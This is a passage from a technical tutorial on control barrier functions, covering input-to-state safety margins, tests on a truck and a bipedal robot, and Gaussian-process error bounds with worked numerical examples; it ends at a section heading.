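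Their remedy is to add $L_g h$ itself to the command. In the example this contributes $x^4$ to $\dot h$, which outgrows the $x^2$ from the disturbance, and the theorem guarantees that $x$ never exceeds 2.25. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, write the resulting condition in the form most later papers use:

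$$L_f h + L_g h\,u \ \ge\ -\gamma h + \frac{\|L_g h\|^2}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon > 0 .$$

A small $\varepsilon$ is cautious here. (In the quadratic program of Kolathaya and Ames, $\varepsilon$ multiplies the squared norm, so there a large value is cautious.)

The size of the larger set follows from completing the square. Let $\delta$ bound the disturbance and write $a = \|L_g h\|$. The disturbance can lower $\dot h$ by at most $a\delta$, so

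$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\gamma h + \frac{a^2}{\varepsilon} - a\delta \ =\ -\gamma h + \left(\frac{a}{\sqrt\varepsilon} - \frac{\sqrt\varepsilon\,\delta}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{\varepsilon\delta^2}{4} \ \ge\ -\gamma h - \frac{\varepsilon\delta^2}{4}.$$

The last expression has the form $-\gamma h - c$ with $c = \varepsilon\delta^2/4$, and the earlier argument gives

$$h \ \ge\ -\frac{\varepsilon\delta^2}{4\gamma}.$$

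For the wall robot $a = 1$, so the added term is a constant margin of $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the margin is 0.1 m/s and the bound on the depth is $10 \times 0.3^2 / 8 = 0.1125$ m. The actual depth is 0.10 m. The bound is 1.25 cm larger because the last step of its derivation drops the squared term.

| $\varepsilon$ | Margin | Guaranteed depth, push of 0.3 m/s | Where the robot settles with the push | Where it stops with no push |
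|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 m/s | at most 0.113 m past | 0.10 m past | 0.05 m short |
| 6.7 | 0.15 m/s | at most 0.075 m past | 0.075 m past | 0.075 m short |
| 3.3 | 0.30 m/s | at most 0.038 m past | on the line | 0.15 m short |
| 2.5 | 0.40 m/s | at most 0.028 m past | 0.05 m short | 0.20 m short |

The bound is exact only when the margin equals half the push. In the last row, it still allows a violation although the robot stops short of the line. It also loosens as the push grows, because it rises with the square of $\delta$ while the actual violation rises linearly. With $\varepsilon = 10$ and a push of 0.6 m/s, the robot settles 0.25 m past the line, while the bound is 0.45 m.

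The filter doesn't use $\delta$, so a designer can choose $\varepsilon$ by trial on the robot and later compute the depth for whatever disturbance occurs. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) also treats ISSf as a bound on the largest violation in terms of the size of the disturbance.

### A margin that fades with distance

A constant $\varepsilon$ has an obvious drawback. It applies the same caution everywhere, including far from the limit where nothing is at risk.

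Alan and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ depend on $h$, and they call the result a tunable ISSf barrier function. Their usual choice is $\varepsilon(h) = \varepsilon_0 e^{\lambda h}$, with $\varepsilon_0 > 0$ and $\lambda \ge 0$. The added term is then

$$\frac{\|L_g h\|^2}{\varepsilon_0}\,e^{-\lambda h},$$

which is strongest near the limit, fades inside the safe set and grows outside it. Setting $\lambda = 0$ recovers the constant version.

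For the wall robot, $\varepsilon_0 = 2.5$ and $\lambda = 10$ per metre give a margin of $0.4\,e^{-10h}$. Without a push, the robot stops where $2h = 0.4\,e^{-10h}$, about 0.085 m from the line, compared with 0.20 m for a constant margin of 0.4 m/s. With the push of 0.3 m/s, the robot with the exponential margin still stops about 0.018 m short of the line.

This works because forward invariance depends on what happens at the boundary, where the margin is still 0.4 m/s. The drawback is a rougher approach. At 0.2 m from the line, the fading margin is only 0.05 m/s, so under the push the robot approaches the line at about 0.65 m/s instead of the intended 0.4 m/s and has to brake harder over the last few centimetres.

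The proof needs one extra condition, $d\varepsilon/dh \ge 0$. The boundary of the larger set now lies where

$$h + \frac{\varepsilon(h)\,\delta^2}{4\gamma} = 0,$$

and the left side changes at the rate

$$\left(1 + \frac{\delta^2}{4\gamma}\,\frac{d\varepsilon}{dh}\right)\dot h .$$

The filter guarantees $\dot h \ge 0$ on that boundary, which keeps the robot inside only if the bracket is positive. If $\varepsilon$ fell steeply enough as $h$ rose, the bracket would turn negative and the argument would fail. Alan and colleagues note that their condition is stricter than necessary, since the bracket stays positive when $\varepsilon$ falls slowly, but it is easy to check. In the example, solving the boundary equation gives a guaranteed depth of 2.25 cm, slightly better than the 2.8 cm for a constant margin of 0.4 m/s.

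If the robot must never cross the real limit, the designer can draw a smaller safe set whose enlarged version fits inside the original one. Alan and colleagues suggest this in a remark. For the wall robot it means moving the line back by the guaranteed depth, and the arithmetic is instructive. With a constant $\varepsilon$, the clearance without a push becomes

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma} + \frac{\varepsilon\delta^2}{4\gamma} \ \ge\ \frac{\delta}{\gamma},$$

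which is never less than the 15 cm that a plain margin of 0.3 m/s already costs. So if the designer knows $\delta$ and cannot tolerate any violation, constant ISSf saves nothing here. The fading margin does save something: 8.5 cm plus 2.25 cm is about 11 cm.

### Cruise control for a truck

Alan and colleagues designed the tunable version for a heavy truck that follows another vehicle and receives its speed and acceleration by radio. The truck's $h$ is the gap minus a safe distance, which depends on both speeds and is 2 m when both vehicles are stopped. In the model, the truck delivers the commanded acceleration immediately. Real engines and brakes respond with a delay, which acts as a disturbance on the command.

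The 2021 test used a detailed truck simulator and a recorded emergency stop from 15 m/s. A controller that met only the plain barrier condition avoided a crash but let $h$ go negative. A constant $\varepsilon$ of 2.5 was not cautious enough, while 1.5 kept $h$ positive but left a large gap even at constant speed, which would likely lead other drivers to cut in. With the fading margin, $h$ stayed positive and the gap at constant speed stayed moderate.

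*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022), from the same group, reports tests on a real tractor unit without a trailer. To make the runs comparable, the team fed the truck a recording of a lead vehicle braking hard from 16 m/s and evaluated $h$ against that recording. The plain filter failed consistently. In the logs, actual acceleration differed from commanded acceleration by up to about 4 m/s², and replaying that disturbance in simulation reproduced the failure. The team then set $\delta = 4.5$ m/s² and tried nine settings of the ISSf filter, running each three times. Six of the settings are shown here.

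| $\varepsilon_0$ | $\lambda$ | Guaranteed: $h$ stays above | Lowest $h$ in the runs | Extra following distance at steady speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 m | −0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

The second and fourth rows describe trucks that drive almost identically, yet one guarantee is 202.5 m and the other 7 m. The paper calls the guarantees for constant $\varepsilon$ "nearly meaningless". They are loose partly because the decay rate is only 0.1 per second, so the last step of the derivation multiplies $\varepsilon\delta^2/4$ by ten. The derivation also drops a squared term, which is large here because it vanishes only if $\|L_g h\| = \varepsilon\delta/2$. That is 9 for $\varepsilon = 4$, whereas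 the truck's value is at most about 2 at these speeds.

Even the best guarantee in the table doesn't exclude a collision. At standstill the vehicles touch when $h = -2$ m, and the tightest bound is −3.8 m. The larger set therefore contains the crash that the limit was meant to prevent, in all nine settings. Nor does a tighter guarantee go with safer driving in these runs, since the setting with the tightest one also had the deepest measured violation. (That violation still left a gap of at least 0.7 m.)

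The evidence that the truck is safe thus comes mainly from the runs, which cover a single braking manoeuvre. The value of $\delta$ comes from the same manoeuvre and could be higher on a wet road or with a heavy trailer.

### Counting only the error that reaches $h$

The ISSf bound depends on the size of the whole disturbance, including the part that leaves $h$ unchanged. Suppose a robot driving beside a wall slips 0.5 m/s along it and 0.1 m/s towards it, for a total slip of 0.51 m/s. With a decay rate of 2 per second and no margin, a bound based on the total slip allows the robot to go 0.25 m past the edge of the safe set, but the slip towards the wall can push it at most 0.05 m past.

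In *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, Taylor and colleagues defined a version that leaves out the harmless part. The idea is to project the motion onto fewer variables and to bound the disturbance there. The most useful projection is $h$ itself. If the filter enforces the barrier condition on its predicted $\dot h$, and the prediction is never wrong by more than $c$, then

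$$h \ \ge\ -\frac{c}{\gamma}.$$

For a linear decay rate, this is the depth formula from the wall example, and it holds for a robot of any dimension. The disturbance may enter anywhere in the dynamics, as long as its effect on $\dot h$ stays within $c$.

The bound on depth depends on how accurate the learned correction is, because $c$ is the worst error that remains after it. If the wall robot has learned a push of 0.25 m/s and the true push is 0.3 m/s, the remaining error is 0.05 m/s and the robot goes at most 2.5 cm past the line. Without the correction or a margin, it would go 15 cm past. A low average error isn't enough, since $c$ has to cover the largest error during the run.

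In their Segway tests, Taylor and colleagues (2020) took $c$ from one more run after training. The learned correction lowered $c$, which raised the lower bound on $h$. But a bound computed from a finished run applies only to that run. To predict a bound for a future run, the designer needs a value of $c$ beforehand.

### Stepping stones

In *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues applied projection-to-state safety to a robot that is harder to control. AMBER-3M is a two-legged robot, 137 cm tall and weighing 22 kg, that moves in a vertical plane. It has point feet and four motors for five joint angles, so it can cross a row of stones only with a dynamic gait. Two barrier functions keep the swinging foot between the front and back edges of a virtual stone, which starts wide and shrinks to the target width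 by the time the foot lands.

These functions constrain a position, so they have relative degree two and the filter uses the exponential construction. The depth argument then applies twice. For the torque-controlled robot at the line, with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an acceleration error of at most $c$, the second function satisfies $h_1 \ge -c/p_2$. Since $h_1 = \dot h + p_1 h$, it follows that

$$h \ \ge\ -\frac{c}{p_1 p_2},$$

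provided that both $h$ and $h_1$ start non-negative. With both rates at 2 per second, an unmodelled acceleration of 0.3 m/s² can push the robot 7.5 cm past the line.

A walking robot can't try out varied commands without falling, so its data don't show how much of the error comes from the drift and how much from the input gain. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict the total error as a function of the state, under whichever controller had produced the data. A new filter changes the commands and therefore the error, so they refitted the network after each episode. Each filter still relies on an estimate fitted to the previous controller's data, and they left the question of whether the process converges to future work.

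In simulation, every limb had ten times the inertia assumed in the filter's model. On stones 4 cm wide, the foot landed up to 2.0 cm outside its limits, and the robot missed a stone and fell. After three episodes of learning, the largest violation was 0.3 cm. Using a fixed worst-case margin instead of learning kept the foot within the limits, but the robot stamped its feet and bent its torso too far.

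On the real robot, the errors came from joint friction and imprecise measurements of mass and inertia. The largest violation fell from 9.2 cm to 1.9 cm after two episodes, and the robot crossed the stones. The filter used a stone width of 8 cm, and the physical stones were 10 cm wide to allow for the remaining error. If the virtual and physical stones share a centre, this adds 1 cm on each side, which is less than the 1.9 cm violation. The largest violation presumably occurred while the foot was still in the air, where the virtual stone has no physical counterpart.

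Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues describe this as the first experimental use of barrier functions on a two-legged robot. Learning cut the violation by about four fifths in two rounds, but this result comes from a single sequence of episodes. They measured the remaining violation afterwards, so there was no guarantee in advance that a 10 cm stone would be wide enough.

### Errors outside the input channel

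The standard ISSf controller assumes that the disturbance adds to the command, as the truck's delayed braking does. Control engineers call such a disturbance matched because the input could cancel it if its value were known, but many model errors are unmatched.

Consider the torque-controlled robot again, and suppose its wheels slip so that it drifts towards the wall at 0.3 m/s. The motors deliver exactly the torque that the filter asks for, so the disturbance on the command is zero and the standard theorem gives a depth of zero. But if the filter takes the velocity from the wheels, the robot comes to rest only when the wheels turn away from the wall at 0.3 m/s. The filter's torque condition then balances at

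$$h = -0.3\,\frac{p_1 + p_2}{p_1 p_2},$$

which is 0.30 m past the line when both rates are 2 per second.

Cohen, Ong and Ames (2026), in *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping*, explain why unmatched errors are harder to handle. Where $L_g h = 0$, the command has no influence on $\dot h$. A matched disturbance has none there either, so with unlimited commands any barrier function designed for the exact model also works for ISSf. An unmatched disturbance can still lower $\dot h$ in those states. The condition then has to include the full gradient,

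$$L_f h + L_g h\,u \ >\ -\alpha(h) + \frac{\|\nabla h\|^2}{\varepsilon},$$

and where $L_g h = 0$ the robot's own drift must satisfy it without help from the motors.

Cohen and colleagues ease this requirement in two ways. If the designer knows the directions in which the disturbance acts, the requirement applies only to the part of the gradient along those directions. They also let the filter adjust the decay rate along with the command, so the designer has to check the condition only on the boundary and outside it. When that isn't enough, they construct a new $h$ by backstepping, which means designing a safe velocity first and then finding the torques that produce it. This works for certain classes of systems, including quadrotors and unicycle-like vehicles.

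So far they have tested it in simulation, on a pendulum and a planar quadrotor, and their results assume no limits on the commands. Work on more complex machines still uses the simpler assumption. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), for example, models the disturbance as a bounded addition to the command. A wrong input gain also acts through the motors, but it fits that model poorly because the resulting error grows with the command meant to correct it.

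## Turning data into error bounds with Gaussian processes

To use the depth formula from input-to-state safety, the designer needs an upper bound on the remaining error before the run. A GP can provide a bound for every state by multiplying the standard deviation of its prediction by a factor $\beta$. This standard deviation is small near past measurements and large elsewhere. Choosing $\beta$ is the hard part, and published choices for barrier filters range from 1 to values given by a formula that easily exceeds 800.

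### Kernel, mean and variance

A kernel $k(x,x')$ expresses how closely the designer expects the errors at two states to agree. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the error and the length scale $\ell$ is the distance over which it changes noticeably. Before any data arrive, the GP predicts zero error everywhere, with standard deviation $s$.

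Suppose the robot has measured residuals $z = (z_1,\dots,z_N)$ at $N$ states, with noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Let the matrix $K$ hold the kernel values between the measured states, and let the vector $k_x$ hold those between a new state $x$ and the measured ones. The posterior mean and variance at $x$ are

$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} z, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_x .$$

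The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements $z$. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the robot measured, not on $z$, so an unexpected measurement does not increase it.

Take the robot at the wall, and let the unmodelled push vary with the distance from the wall. Set $s = 0.3$ m/s, $\ell = 0.2$ m and $\sigma_n = 0.07$ m/s, which is the label noise of the 5 mm range sensor read every 0.1 s. The robot has measured a residual of $-0.3$ m/s at 0.4 m from the wall and $-0.2$ m/s at 0.6 m. Then

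$$K+\sigma_n^2 I = \begin{bmatrix} 0.0949 & 0.0546\\ 0.0546 & 0.0949\end{bmatrix}, \qquad (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}z = \begin{bmatrix} -2.91\\ -0.43\end{bmatrix}.$$

At 0.5 m, halfway between the two measurements, both entries of $k_x$ are 0.0794. The mean is $0.0794 \times (-2.91-0.43) \approx -0.27$ m/s. The variance is $0.09 - 0.0844 = 0.0056$, so the standard deviation is about 0.075 m/s, a quarter of what it was before the measurements.

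### The margin in the barrier condition

The filter adds the mean to its predicted $\dot h$ and subtracts $\beta$ standard deviations:

$$\nabla h^\top\big(\hat f + \hat g u\big) + \mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) \ \ge\ -\gamma h(x).$$

If the true error in $\dot h$ lies within $\beta\sigma(x)$ of $\mu(x)$, the true robot satisfies $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ and the exponential argument applies as before. The margin $\beta\sigma(x)$, which changes with the state, replaces the constant $r$, and the filter is still a quadratic program. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general form in which $\mu$ and $\sigma$ also depend on the command, which makes the constraint a second-order cone constraint.

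With $\beta = 2$ and a decay rate of 2 per second, the two measurements have this effect on a robot that keeps requesting 1 m/s towards the wall:

| Distance from the wall | Mean | Standard deviation | Margin | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | −0.27 m/s | 0.07 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.58 m/s towards the wall |
| 0.2 m | −0.16 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 0.46 m/s | 0.22 m/s away |
| 0 m | −0.04 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.59 m/s | 0.63 m/s away |

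If the true push is a steady 0.3 m/s towards the wall, the robot comes to rest about 17 cm short of it. With a fixed margin of 0.3 m/s, it could have gone all the way to the wall. The GP filter stops the robot earlier because it doesn't assume that the push never exceeds 0.3 m/s, and it has no data close to the wall. If the GP is refitted with new data as the robot moves forward, the standard deviation falls and the robot can go further.

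### If the error is a draw from the prior

The Bayesian argument for $\beta$ assumes that the true error is a random function drawn from the GP prior and that the measurement noise is Gaussian. Given the data, the error at any one state then follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Only an error below $\mu - \beta\sigma$ endangers the robot. The error stays above this bound with probability 84% for $\beta = 1$, 97.7% for $\beta = 2$ and 99.9% for $\beta = 3$.

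Those percentages hold for a single state chosen in advance, whereas a filter relies on its bound at every state the robot passes. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, extend the argument to a whole region. They imagine a grid of $M$ points so fine that every state in the region lies within a distance $\tau$ of one of them. At one grid point, a normal variable strays more than $b$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-b^2/2}$. The probability that this happens at any of the $M$ points is therefore at most $M e^{-b^2/2}$. Setting this equal to the allowed failure probability $\delta$ gives

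$$b = \sqrt{2\ln(M/\delta)} .$$

The error bound includes a term for the maximum change in the error and the GP's prediction between grid points. This term shrinks as the grid becomes finer. To compute it, the designer needs a Lipschitz constant for the true error, which is a limit on how steeply that error can vary.

Nobody has to build the grid, so it can be extremely fine. For distances between 0 and 1 m, a spacing parameter $\tau$ of one micrometre gives $M = 500{,}000$, and with $\delta = 0.05$ the multiplier is 5.7. The additive term in the two-measurement example is then at most about 0.01 m/s. With four state variables, each scaled to the range 0 to 1, the same $\tau$ requires up to $10^{24}$ points, but the multiplier rises only to 10.8.

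### If the error is a fixed function of limited complexity

The frequentist argument treats the error as a fixed, unknown function, so only the measurement noise is random. Instead of a prior, the designer supplies a bound $B$ on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions for which this norm is finite. The norm measures the function's complexity relative to the kernel. For a function built from kernel bumps, $\sum_i a_i k(x_i,\cdot)$, the squared norm is $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j)$. In the example, a push that peaks at 0.3 m/s at one place and fades on both sides exactly as the kernel does has norm 1, and doubling its strength doubles the norm.

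Without noise, the bound is simply

$$|\text{error}(x) - \mu(x)| \le B\,\sigma(x),$$

so the norm bound itself serves as the multiplier. Noise adds a further term, and the frequentist theorems differ mainly in how they control it.

$B$ is hard to find. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that it cannot currently be derived from typical engineering knowledge. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the norm from data, with statistical guarantees on the estimate.

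With the squared exponential kernel, a draw from the prior is almost always too rough to have finite norm. A draw is an infinite sum $\sum_i f_i\phi_i$ of fixed functions $\phi_i$, where the coefficients $f_i$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance $\lambda_i$. Its squared norm is $\sum_i f_i^2/\lambda_i$. Every term averages 1, so the sum is infinite with probability one.

A bounded norm does not imply the Bayesian assumption either. The Bayesian theorem allows its bound to fail for a fraction $\delta$ of functions drawn from the prior. The set of functions with finite norm has probability zero under the prior, so the bound could fail for all of them without contradicting the theorem.

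In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) argue that robust control needs a frequentist bound, because a particular robot has one fixed error function. Lederer and colleagues object that the RKHS norm is hard to bound even for a known function, and that the RKHS excludes many plausible errors. Both points are fair. The Bayesian probability has a clear meaning for a fleet of robots whose errors vary as the prior describes, but for a single robot on a single floor it expresses only the designer's belief.

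A constant push of 0.3 m/s meets neither assumption, because every non-zero constant function has infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel, and a sample from the prior is constant with probability zero. The usual fix is to add a constant to the kernel. If that constant is $0.3^2$, the push has norm 1.

### A multiplier of 813

Castañeda and colleagues take $\beta$ from a theorem that Srinivas and colleagues proved in 2010 for bandit problems, in which an algorithm searches for the best of many options through noisy trials:

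$$\beta = \sqrt{2\eta^2 + 300\,\kappa_{N+1}\ln^3\!\left(\frac{N+1}{\delta}\right)} .$$

Here $\eta$ bounds the RKHS norm, and $\kappa_{N+1}$ is the maximum information gain, the most that $N+1$ measurements could reveal about the error, wherever the robot took them. The noise must average zero and never exceed $\sigma_n$ in magnitude. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound then holds simultaneously for all states and commands in a bounded region and for every number of measurements, which later allows a guarantee over a whole run.

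For $\eta = 1$, $\kappa = 5$, $N = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$,

$$\beta = \sqrt{2 + 1500 \times 7.61^3} \approx \sqrt{661{,}000} \approx 813 .$$

With a standard deviation of 0.07 m/s, the margin would be 57 m/s for a robot that drives at 1 m/s. Reducing the margin to 0.3 m/s would take more than 300,000 measurements at the same spot, even if $\kappa$ stayed at 5. The norm bound contributes only 2 of the 661,000 under the square root, and raising $\eta$ from 1 to 100 increases $\beta$ only to 825. Almost all of $\beta$ therefore comes from the constants and logarithms in the proof.

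Experiments commonly use a constant of 2 or 3 instead. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the theorem's guarantee no longer holds with such a constant, and that nobody knows how to derive the constant from properties of the real system. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested a constant of 2 on 100 random functions with RKHS norm 10, and some left the band. It also ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only settings its bound predicts to be safe, 10,000 times with this constant, and some runs violated the safety limit. These failures are unsurprising because even the noise-free bound has a multiplier of 10 at this norm.

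### Tighter bounds

The choice is no longer between 813 and a guess. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a bound with

$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\kappa + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)} .$$

They require the noise to be sub-Gaussian with parameter $R$, meaning roughly that large values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. Any zero-mean noise that stays within $\pm R$ meets this condition, so the theorem covers every case the older one does. In units of the noise level, $R = 1$, and the example's other values give $\beta \approx 5.2$. (The theorem sets the GP's noise variance to $1 + 2/T$ in these units, where $T$ is the planned number of measurements, so its $\sigma$ differs slightly from the one above.) Under this theorem, two measurements at the same spot bring the margin below 0.3 m/s.

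Castañeda and colleagues published their filter four years after this result but used the older formula for $\beta$. Their barrier constraint works with any valid $\beta$, so a designer can substitute the smaller value.

The information gain $\kappa$ is still awkward, because it refers to the most informative measurements the robot could have taken. Known formulas describe how it grows with the number of measurements, but a filter needs an actual number. Fiedler and colleagues replace it with a quantity computed from the states the robot did visit:

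$$\beta_N = B + R\sqrt{\ln\det\big(K + \bar\lambda I\big) - 2\ln\delta}, \qquad \bar\lambda = \max(1,\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the GP assumes. For the two measurements at the wall, with $B = 1$ and everything in units of the noise level, this gives 4.4. The designer can compute it only after collecting the data, so it does not predict how many measurements the robot will need.

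This theorem, like the one it builds on, allows each measurement location to depend on earlier readings, as happens when the designer refits the filter between runs. If the locations do not depend on the noise, another bound from Fiedler and colleagues applies, and it gives 0.26 m/s instead of 0.33 m/s at 0.5 m from the wall.

Their tests used 50 random functions on an interval. For each function, they drew 50 noisy samples, fitted a GP and checked whether the band contained the function, repeating this 10,000 times. When the GP used the same kernel that had generated the functions, the average multiplier was between 4.2 and 5.0, depending on the kernel and on $\delta$. The band contained the entire function every time, even at $\delta = 0.1$, which permits 1,000 failures in 10,000, so the bound is still conservative. In a simulated control task, a mass on a spring with unknown friction,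 the bound restricted the controller far less than the worst-case bound assumed before learning.

The table compares the multipliers at $\delta = 0.05$ and shows the margin each produces where the standard deviation is 0.07 m/s.

| Source of the multiplier | The error must be | The noise must be | Multiplier | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, used by Castañeda and colleagues | of norm at most 1 | zero-mean and bounded | 813 | 57 m/s |
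| Chowdhury and Gopalan | of norm at most 1 | sub-Gaussian | 5.2 | 0.37 m/s |
| Fiedler and colleagues, two measurements | of norm at most 1 | sub-Gaussian | 4.4 | 0.31 m/s |
| Lederer and colleagues, one state variable | a draw from the prior, with a known Lipschitz constant | Gaussian | 5.7 | 0.40 m/s, plus 0.01 |

Even the usable multipliers are about twice the usual 2 or 3. With a multiplier of 4.4 instead of 2, the robot with two measurements stops 29 cm from the wall instead of 17 cm.

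### How much nearby data helps

Once $\beta$ is a single-digit number, the standard deviation decides how cautious the filter is. For kernels that depend only on distance and decrease with it, Lederer and colleagues bound the variance by counting the measurements near the query state. If $n$ measurements lie within a distance $\rho$ of $x$, then

$$\sigma^2(x) \ \le\ k(0) - \frac{k(\rho)^2}{k(0) + \sigma_n^2/n},$$

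where $k(\rho)$ is the kernel value at distance $\rho$. With the wall example's kernel and noise, the formula limits the standard deviation as follows.

| Measurements nearby | All within 5 cm | All within 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 m/s | 0.070 m/s |
| 10 | 0.077 m/s | 0.027 m/s |
| 100 | 0.074 m/s | 0.017 m/s |

Going from 10 to 100 measurements hardly lowers the values in the 5 cm column. The formula assumes that every measurement lies at the full distance $\rho$, and averaging cannot remove the uncertainty about how the error changes over those 5 cm. To reduce the uncertainty further, the robot has to measure closer to the query state.

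The number of measurements needed to cover the state space grows quickly with the number of state variables. Placing a measurement within 0.01 of every point takes 50 measurements for one variable that ranges over an interval of length 1. For four such variables, the covering formula that Lederer and colleagues use for their grid gives up to 100 million. But a robot rarely needs such coverage. Their analysis shows that the variance at a state can vanish even if the data become dense only along a line through it. A robot that repeats the same route collects this kind of data, so the variance falls along the route but stays high beside it.

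More data also slow the filter down, even when the designer is not refitting the GP. With $N$ measurements, computing each mean takes $N$ multiplications, but computing each variance takes about $N^2$, and the filter needs a variance at every control step. For 10,000 measurements, that is about 100 million multiplications per step.

The 2021 test by Castañeda and colleagues was a much smaller simulation, in which a car with twice the mass used in its model had to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. With a filter based on the nominal model, the car got too close after about seven seconds. After seven episodes and 189 measurements, the car with the GP filter kept a safe distance and drove almost as it did with a filter based on the true dynamics. Solving the program took 7.4 ms per step on a laptop.

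The memory limits described earlier, which keep only 100 or 300 measurements, need not break the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues note that their theorem still applies to a GP that uses a subset of the data, as long as the kernel stays fixed. Discarding measurements raises the variance and widens the margin, which reduces performance but not safety.

### When the noise has a hard limit

Sometimes all the designer knows about the noise is that it never exceeds some value $\bar\epsilon$. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones derived error bounds for this case in 2020 that involve no probability. A simple version follows from the formula for the mean. Write $\mu(x) = \sum_i w_i z_i$, where the weights $w_i$ are the entries of $(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_x$. The noise can shift this sum by at most $\bar\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so

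$$|\text{error}(x) - \mu(x)| \ \le\ B\,\sigma(x) + \bar\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

At 0.5 m from the wall, both weights are 0.53. With $B = 1$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.07$ m/s, the bound is $0.075 + 0.074 \approx 0.15$ m/s. This is less than half the probabilistic bound with multiplier 4.4, and it has no failure probability.

With many measurements, the comparison reverses. As the robot takes more measurements at one spot, $\sigma$ tends to zero but the sum of the weights tends to 1, so the bound never drops below $\bar\epsilon$. If every reading were off by 0.07 m/s in the same direction, no amount of data would reveal the error. The probabilistic theorems avoid this floor by assuming the noise has zero mean.

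Labels from numerical differentiation can violate that assumption, because the bias from a long measuring interval recurs on every run. Castañeda and colleagues reduce this bias by assigning each label to the midpoint of the recorded interval. A designer who cannot rule out the bias should include it in $\bar\epsilon$ or shorten the interval.

### A GP filter against a point prediction

*ProBF* tests whether the margin helps in practice. Among the commands that, according to the GP, meet the barrier condition with a chosen probability, Kumar and colleagues select the one nearest to the requested command. On the simulated Segway, they start with a multiplier of 1. If no command satisfies the constraint at some step, they lower the multiplier until one does and use the lower value for the rest of the episode.

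The neural-network filter used for comparison has no margin, and it failed about twice as often as the GP filter on the Segway. On the quadrotor, where only dips of $h$ below $-0.05$ counted as failures, the failure rate was 38.8% with the neural-network filter and 11.1% with the GP filter, or about 35 and 10 of 90 trials. The results varied widely between training runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the difference in failure rates is about twice its standard error on the Segway and more than three times its standard error on the quadrotor, so the quadrotor result is better supported.

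The two filters differ in both the regression method and the margin, so we cannot tell from these rates which difference helped. When the Segway started near the edge of the training region, the GP's mean prediction alone let it slip out, but the GP filters with a margin kept it inside. Since both use GPs, this suggests that the margin matters, though it is only one starting point.

The GP filter's 24% failure rate on the Segway is unsurprising with a multiplier of 1. The error bound then holds with only 84% probability at a single state, and only if the error is a draw from the prior. A trial passes through many states, and a breach at any of them counts as a failure.

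## Uncertain input effects and when the filter has no solution

The margins so far depended only on the state, so a robot with unlimited commands can always overcome them by braking harder. When the input gain has an error, braking harder also increases the uncertainty, and in some states no command meets the barrier condition.

### An error that grows with the command

Write the error in $\dot h$ as $b(x) + a(x)^\top u$ again, with $b$ for the drift and $a$ for the input gain. Suppose the designer has estimates $\hat b$ and $\hat a$, with $|b-\hat b| \le r_b$ and $\|a-\hat a\| \le r_a$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in $\hat a$ can lower $\dot h$ by up to $r_a\|u\|$. To be safe in the worst case, the filter has to enforce

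$$\nabla h^\top(\hat f + \hat g u) + \hat b + \hat a^\top u - r_b - r_a\|u\| \ \ge\ -\gamma h .$$

An additive push contributes only $r_b$. The term $r_a\|u\|$ counts against every command, including the ones that brake.

Two abbreviations make the structure visible. Let $w = \hat g^\top\nabla h + \hat a$ be the estimated effect of the command on $\dot h$, and let $v = \nabla h^\top\hat f + \hat b + \gamma h$ be the room left when the command is zero. The condition becomes

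$$r_b + r_a\|u\| \ \le\ w^\top u + v .$$

A constraint with the length of a vector on the left and a linear expression on the right is a second-order cone constraint. The commands that satisfy it form a convex set, so a solver can still find the one closest to the request. (With a single motor, $\|u\|$ is just $|u|$, and two linear constraints do the same job.)

Each unit of command adds $r_a$ to the left side of the inequality and at most $\|w\|$ to the right. If $r_a \ge \|w\|$ and the inequality fails at zero command, no command can satisfy it.

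### A kernel for errors that depend on the command

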